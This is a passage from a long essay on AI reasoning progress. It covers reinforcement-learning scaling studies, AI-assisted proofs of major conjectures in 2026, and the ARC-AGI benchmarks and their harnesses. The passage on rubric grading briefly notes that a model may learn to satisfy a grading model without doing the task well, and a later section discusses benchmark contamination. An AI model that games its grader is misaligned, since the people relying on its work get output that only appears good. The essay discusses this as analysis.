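If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pretrained model therefore has to succeed sometimes before this training can improve it, and engineers need a supply of problems that it solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues left out problems where every attempt had the same result and stopped using any that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

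In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the method can work without worked examples to imitate. It trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. The model's score on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from about 16% to 71%. Its written reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of the compute that DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

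### Longer working at inference

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole problem into very few of these calculations. Writing out its working lets the model spread the problem over thousands of tokens and read its earlier results back from the text.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company published charts showing that the model's AIME scores rose steadily with each multiplication of the compute used in reasoning training, or of inference compute, the compute a model uses while it works on a problem. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

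The last 19 points therefore required about a thousand times as much compute per problem, as well as a way to choose among the attempts. A majority vote works for numerical answers, which can match exactly, but not for business plans, since no two of a thousand will be identical.

### More scaling, or a new idea?

Both optimists and breakthrough realists count o1 as evidence for their side. Optimists point out that reinforcement learning is decades old, that researchers had been prompting models to write out their reasoning since 2022, and that o1 was still a transformer. Sutton had named search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more compute. In the optimists' view, o1 applied more compute to both.

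Realists can reply that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built by scaling up the older training method, scored about five points below o1 on the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Kaplan used. Reasoning training also changed the training objective from predicting text to succeeding at a task, which is more than an increase in scale.

The realists are right that adding compute to the fixed recipe would not have produced o1. But the idea behind o1 doesn't seem to have been very deep. DeepSeek published its own working version four months after OpenAI announced o1, which suggests that a skilled team with enough computers could build one once it knew that the approach worked. o1 shows that the recipe can lack a necessary idea, and that companies may find and copy such an idea quickly. It is little evidence about ideas that lack such obvious, readily available ingredients.

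### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

Companies had increased their spending on reasoning training long before anyone published a good way to predict the returns. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question. They trained the same model with many variants of the method and tracked its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

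R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, the formula gives:

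| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 80% |
| Four times | 94% |
| Ten times | 99% |

This differs from pretraining, where each hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining reducible error. In reasoning training, a sixteenfold increase around the midpoint brings nearly all of the gain, and the next sixteenfold adds only the last 6%. The curve is still predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the result at 100,000.

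For a given model, problem set and method, more compute improves results only up to a ceiling. The best method's ceiling was 61% on the held-out problems. Engineers can raise the ceiling by changing the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, but slowed early progress. Several other popular techniques only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

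A larger model helped most. It passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reasoning-training compute, and its ceiling was much higher. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also ranks model size as the most effective of the four ways to scale this training. So better pretraining improves both the base model and what reasoning training can make of it.

These findings fit the view that compute plus ordinary engineering keeps improving AI. Khatri and colleagues' best method combined only existing techniques. However, their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and they left open how well the improvement carries over to other kinds of work, which is what architectural sceptics doubt.

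### Toby Ord's estimate of the cost

Toby Ord made the pessimistic case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times the training compute. Ord estimated that an improvement equal to a full GPT generation might take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

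Ord attributes the inefficiency of reasoning training to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model can compare its prediction with every token. In reasoning training, it may write 12,000 tokens and learn only whether the result was right or wrong. Ord also argues that much of the apparent gain from this training comes from the model working longer, which customers pay for every time they use it.

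Companies could increase the compute for reasoning training quickly at first because they started with so little. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would have made the two equal. OpenAI had already increased its reasoning training more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Once reasoning training matches pretraining, it can only grow about as fast as a company's total compute. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) expected this growth to slow by 2026 for this reason.

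The growth in spending may have slowed, but the models kept improving. Between o1 and the end of 2026 they went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis, and no company can have increased its reinforcement learning a millionfold in that time. Ord's estimate is best read as the computing power needed for progress when the method and base model stay the same, and companies changed both. His figures are a good argument against scaling a fixed method and base model, but they can't reliably predict how far a company can get by improving them.

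### Whether the training adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reasoning training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining. They gave the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and credited a model with solving it if any of its attempts succeeded.

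If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model looks much better, averaging 45% against the base model's 11%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the easy one.

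Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of small open models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models already assigned fairly high probability to most of the trained models' solutions. On this evidence, the training made the models more reliable but somewhat narrower.

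Other researchers objected that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the working by hand for this reason. Xumeng Wen and colleagues later counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many attempts. Another objection was that the training runs had been too short. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 hours on a mixture of tasks and found solution strategies that the base model lacked.

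The distinction between adding ability and bringing out existing ability also breaks down for long tasks. If a proof takes 1,000 correct choices and the base model has a 95% chance of making each one, it will finish about once in 10²² attempts. If training raises that chance to 99.9%, the model will finish more than a third of the time. No single step required a new skill, but in practice only the trained model can prove the theorem.

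Yue and colleagues also found that training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one let it solve problems that it could not solve before, even with many attempts. A company can do the same across generations by adding a reasoning model's successful solutions to the training text of the next base model, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening already. So even if the base model's repertoire limits a single round of training, it need not limit what models can do after many rounds.

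### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a prominent problem in geometry. OpenAI said that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no software to steer it through proof strategies. On 6 October the company released 706 more results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these each came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is available by subscription. So a research result no longer needs an extraordinary amount of inference compute, though that average includes both easy and hard problems.

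Many of these proofs, and the three below, have been written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out the theorem and every step of the argument, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.

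**The local smoothing conjecture.** Christopher Sogge proposed this conjecture about waves in 1991. A wave can focus very strongly, as light does behind a lens, but according to the conjecture this cannot last long, and the focusing at a typical moment is far weaker than at its peak. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

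The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture says that a shape containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"; 杨, 2026) reports that the key to the new proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. This matters to the debate because constructing a suitable equation is closer to having an idea than to doing a long calculation.

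**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of what is now called the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, a known formula gives the number of primes below x with an error of at most roughly the square root of x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day.

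Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone.

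**The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** Topologists treat two spaces as the same if a continuous, reversible map connects them. A stricter test also requires the map and its inverse to be smooth. The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere under the first test also matches it under the second. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which pass the first test but fail the second.

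One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the checker accepted the proof with only the standard axioms and no gaps. The main paper reaches the result by a different route, which has no Lean proof yet. People had done a good deal of the groundwork for this route. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) explains that it follows a research programme that Morrison helped to develop and uses tools that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined.

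### Which predictions the proofs refute

Forecasters had not expected this so soon. The eminent mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams adds that a group of forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. Both predictions were mistaken about timing, and neither was based on a theory of what transformers can do.

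The proofs weaken one such theory. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts think AI systems work mainly by memorising and interpolating, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Defenders of this view can still say that the models recombine known methods. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians cannot say which of the two Alpöge's 17 million lines contain until they understand them. But most human mathematics also recombines known methods, so if "interpolation" includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, it is not much of a limitation.

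Sceptics also predicted that neural networks would need symbolic AI to reason well. Because Lean works by explicit logical rules, a sceptic may credit these results to hybrid systems. But for local smoothing, the model had its proof on 18 October, a day before the Lean version, which suggests that Lean confirmed an argument the language model had already found. The sceptic's claim is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, where the Lean code is the only complete proof.

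The broader sceptical claim, that the architecture cannot reach AGI, survives all three proofs. Very little economically valuable work consists of proving theorems.

### When no program can check the answer

Mathematics may be the field that suits these models best. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Reasoning training gives good reason to expect such a gap. A reliable checker supplies the reward during training and lets a model discard its failures and try again at inference, but open-ended tasks, such as a lawyer's decision whether to settle a case, have no such checker.

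The proofs offer a fair test because the same systems worked on the same subject with and without a checker. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can judge whether a paper explains it well. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Huiberts complains in *Community and Company* that OpenAI's manuscripts lack proper attribution, contain errors and are inconsistently formatted. Huiberts blames the company for not caring, and OpenAI has promised better exposition, so a lack of effort may explain part of the difference in quality between the proofs and the exposition. But Alpöge did try to make the proof readable, and his result is what Kapoor and colleagues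 would predict.

Evidence from other professions is less favourable to them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which expert graders compared the work of AI systems with that of people on tasks from 44 occupations, from engineering to nursing. The graders rated the best system's work as good as or better than the human work 47.6% of the time. The models came close to parity even though no program could have marked most of that work. But someone had specified each task precisely in advance, so the weakness may lie less in tasks without a checker than in tasks where the worker must first decide what needs doing. METR's tests of tasks that call for judgement are also relevant to this question, but ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, cannot settle it because its answers are checkable.

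In 2024, checkable work mostly meant calculations that ended in a number or programs that could be tested, but by 2026 it included whole research proofs. Developers have started to extend the method to medical advice and similar work by having experts write a list of criteria and a second model grade each answer against it. Optimists expect this to shrink the gap, one field after another. However, a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task well. This is a greater risk with a language model that grades essays than with a proof checker, which is very hard to fool. If solving this problem requires a new kind of training signal, the breakthrough realists will have been right that an idea was missing.

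Choosing the problem is even harder to reward, because a field may take decades to find out whether a question was a good one, while a training program can verify a correct proof within minutes. People had already posed the conjectures behind all three proofs, some more than a century earlier, and had agreed that they were worth solving. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February research round-up that evaluation will have to move from solving problems to working out which ones to solve.

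## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles designed so that what a model had already read would help it as little as possible. A model that proves a new theorem, by contrast, has first read a great deal of mathematics. Language models failed the puzzles for almost five years. Scores then rose so quickly that the organisers have replaced the test twice and are working on a third replacement.

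### Intelligence as efficient learning

AI researchers usually measure progress by comparing the scores of people and machines on a chosen task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can get a system to any level of skill at a given task. A high score then reflects the developer's effort, and the system may still fail at a task that nobody prepared it for.

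Chollet uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it and could probably learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, which may have got its skill in another way. Chollet credits the intelligence to the researchers who wrote the program.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formal definition is long, but its core is a ratio:

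efficiency on a task ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice or data it gets. If two systems reach the same score on the same task, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less knowledge and practice to get there.

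*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This doubt matters more for AGI in the economic sense. An employer who needs a contract checked cares whether the system can do it, regardless of how much text it was trained on. Learning efficiency matters to that employer mainly when the work keeps changing and nobody has training data for the next task.

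### How a grid puzzle works

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. It should need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry.

In one of the public training puzzles, each input is a three-by-three grid of cells, each black or coloured, and each output is a nine-by-nine grid. A person may first notice that an output divides into nine blocks, each the size of the input. Some blocks are black, and each of the others is a copy of the input. Comparing the examples shows that a block is a copy if the input cell in the same position is coloured. The test input has six coloured cells, so the answer has six copies, with 36 coloured cells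 in all. The solver gets credit only if all 81 cells are right.

The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one helps little. The organisers keep the puzzles they use for official scores private. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

### The flat years and o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the test. Over those four years, pretraining on more text with more compute made models far better at exams such as MMLU but hardly better at these puzzles. In 2020, a program with no language model scored about 20% by trying combinations of operations its programmer had written by hand.

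Scores rose when systems began doing more work on each puzzle after seeing it, an approach researchers call test-time adaptation. One method, test-time training, briefly trains the model on the puzzle's own examples before it answers. It reached 53.5% in ARC Prize's 2024 competition. Another method lets the model reason at length. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 18% in ARC Prize's tests of September 2024, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

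In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public puzzles, and later sold a different version. Even so, a change of method added about 70 points within months, after four years of larger pretrained models had added five. This is the best evidence in the debate against scaling a fixed method. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, adds that models which answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

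Very small systems have also done well. The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won a 2025 ARC Prize award, solved around 45% of ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising its own draft answer. It has about 7 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. Breakthrough realists can cite it as evidence that a good idea matters more than size. But it was built for puzzles like these and cannot write an email, so it also shows that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without being general.

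### ARC-AGI-2

The second version came out in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means within the puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on the first version.

The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24.03%. The team used a 4-billion-parameter model, artificial training puzzles and test-time training, and spent $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Contestants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use GPT or Claude. Companies without those restrictions were already doing better. The start-up Poetiq had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, had the model fix any errors, and combined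 several runs. ARC Prize (2025) called such methods "refinement loops" and still thought that AGI would need new ideas.

ARC Prize's results table shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026 and that GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. The offline contestants scored nearly as high. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

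*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder compressed an open language model with 176 billion parameters so that it could run for 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary engineering choices rather than any single component. That fits the optimists' view, that compute and engineering are enough, better than the view that one breakthrough is missing.

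High scores on the first two versions may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from an ability to adapt to new ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has covered the likely puzzles so densely that it needs to adapt little to solve a new one. A developer who trains this way is buying skill in the sense that Chollet described in 2019. The foundation believes that frontier models have had this kind of training, whether or not their developers intended it. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in the grid, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

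*PotARCin* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model that produces the right grid can also use the same rule in closely related tasks, as a person who understood the rule could.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

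In the public game ls20, the player must discover the rules by trying things out. The keys move a small block around a map. A symbol in the corner of the screen changes when the block passes over a certain tile. The map also has a door with its own symbol, and the level ends when the block reaches the door while the two symbols match. Each move uses energy, and a player who runs out loses one of three lives. Pressing keys at random completes the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the designers wanted random play to complete them less than once in 10,000 attempts.

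The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For a level that people complete in h actions and the AI completes in a,

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the AI has used five times as many actions as people need, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

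Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose that an AI matches the human count on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 ≈ 47%.

The final score is the average over all games. There are 25 public games, 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models, and another 55 for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, which makes them more difficult to prepare for.

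Most people would score below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The human count for a level comes from someone in the middle of the group that completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

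Some other features of the comparison favour people and some favour machines, and the net effect is hard to judge. Only actions count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. But people look at a picture, while the model usually reads a list of 4,096 numbers. The paper argues that perceiving the grid is the main difficulty and planning is secondary. The foundation disagrees, because a model with suitable help solved some games from the same numbers.

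### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test.

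| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test, on the easier public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, but its run cost about $340 per game. Most of the games take only a few minutes for a person who solves them, so the model costs far more than a person would.

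The offline competitors on ARC-AGI-3 are further behind. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won that part of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Some commercial models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3's games despite doing well on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October.

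### What each harness lets the model remember

At first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it expected that a real AGI would not need help designed for a particular task and had evidence that such help can mislead. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A later harness called Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99% for Schema on the public games. The foundation doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of progress, since anyone can design a system around those games. It has released its own program that scores 100%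 by replaying human moves.

OpenAI found that the software in the plain setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only past moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part of it. If a model playing ls20 works out on move 12 that a certain tile changes the symbol, it has to work this out again on move 13 unless it wrote it in its reply.

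OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He grants that results from companies using different settings may not be strictly comparable, and wants the companies to report settings and costs clearly. Since September the foundation has published results from a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and from a provider adapter, which preserves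 the reasoning and uses compaction.

Critics of OpenAI emphasized the gap. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models ran in different harnesses.

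The second objection is right, but the headline goes too far. Most of the improvement came from the model. With much the same settings as the adapter, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, so the harness cannot explain Astra's 99.9% on the harder ones. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

The gap reflects the standard harness more than Astra's ability to work out a game. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves partly measures note-taking. That is a useful skill, and Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra, but customers who give either model a long job will normally leave its memory on. The adapter's main drawback is that outsiders cannot read the reasoning it preserves, which makes it harder for them to learn how the model won.

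### How the three sides explain Astra's score

Optimists emphasize the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models could not do the test at first, and its designers had taken care to make the private games unfamiliar, but a general-purpose model beat it in a little over five months without any publicly known new architecture. Optimists predict that failures will shrink with each generation of models, and on this test they did.

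Breakthrough realists credit test-time adaptation for progress on ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-1, scaling pretraining did very little until models could reason about each puzzle at test time, and on ARC-AGI-3 a model that keeps its reasoning does far better than one that loses it. Frieder's entry for the ARC-AGI-3 games, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, works in a similar way. It tests guesses about a game with short runs of moves, then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable programs into files. The test games don't change its parameters. The realists are right that adaptation made the difference, but their argument explains past progress better than it predicts future progress, because every leading company now uses test-time adaptation. To show that another idea is missing, they need a test that models still fail with adaptation.

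The foundation's account of AI's limits belongs in this camp, but Astra's results are some evidence against it. In its paper on the third version, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows the field well and the model can get exact feedback on its answers. It argued that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. Yet Astra mastered games that were designed to be unlike existing ones. Either the model can reason further beyond what it knows than the foundation thought in March, or it was trained on a great many similar games. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show which explanation is right.

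Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), saw support for symbolic world models. A world model is an internal model of how an environment behaves, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. A symbolic one consists of explicit rules. The foundation's observations fit his view. It reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. People had to build this procedure into the Schema harness in July, but by September a model was doing something similar in a general-purpose harness.

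A system without any neural network gives Marcus some further support. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules to explain each grid puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's winning neural system from 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either scored alone.

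Marcus has long said that AI needs symbols and rules, and Astra's notes are good evidence that they help. But he has also doubted that deep learning can supply them, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a neural network wrote Astra's rules without a separate symbolic component, much as a person might with pencil and paper. Anyone who expected that current architectures could never build explicit models of unfamiliar environments has to explain Astra's results in these games. Objecting only that the models need to write things down concedes most of the case that they can build such models.

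### What a replaced benchmark can show

When Astra reached 99.9%, the foundation did not announce that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each version of the test to measure the "residual gap" between that and current AI. Chollet has long been harsher about the industry. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 charge, made before o3, that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models. That charge is hard to reconcile with language models' later results on his own tests.

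The foundation's definition requires it to keep designing new tests, which optimists sometimes criticize as moving the goalposts. Under that definition, a gap exists as long as designers can find tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and AI does not, and designers have found such tasks for each version. In March 2026, models that had nearly solved the first two versions scored below 1% on games that untrained people could complete. High scores on the earlier versions had therefore not been evidence of general learning ability, even if they had seemed to be at the time.

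Low scores on a new version are also weaker evidence than they look. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects that choice and can't show how large the remaining gap is. The time models take to reach a high score is more informative. They took five years on ARC-AGI-1, where o3 reached 87.5%. They took at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that acceleration must come from the attention the test now gets, since companies compete over it and contestants can win large prizes.

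A perfect score also doesn't settle whether a model meets Chollet's definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a person and a model may use equally few moves without having formed the same concepts or revised the same guesses. A more basic problem involves the ratio Chollet started from, because action efficiency counts the experience a model gains during the game but not the experience it had in training. If a company trained its model on 100,000 invented games, the model's score would rise, but its intelligence, as Chollet defines it, might not. People also bring decades of experience to the games, but nobody has found a fair way to compare that experience with a model's training.

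ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will target the "invention gap", the foundation's term for tasks that require a new idea because known ones are not enough. This is closer to what breakthrough realists and sceptics think AI lacks. But the test may lose its most persuasive feature, that any untrained adult could attempt the tasks and see that they were easy, because most people do not invent new ideas on demand either.

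## Planning puzzles and the accumulation of errors

Unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, who have to discover the rules, a model taking a planning test gets all the rules at the start. It has to find a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another. Architectural sceptics have cited these tests for years, because language models did badly on problems that an ordinary search program solves in under a second. Many sceptics explain this by arguing that a model that writes one token after another will make a mistake sooner or later, and that a longer plan gives it more chances to do so.

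### Blocksworld with the names changed

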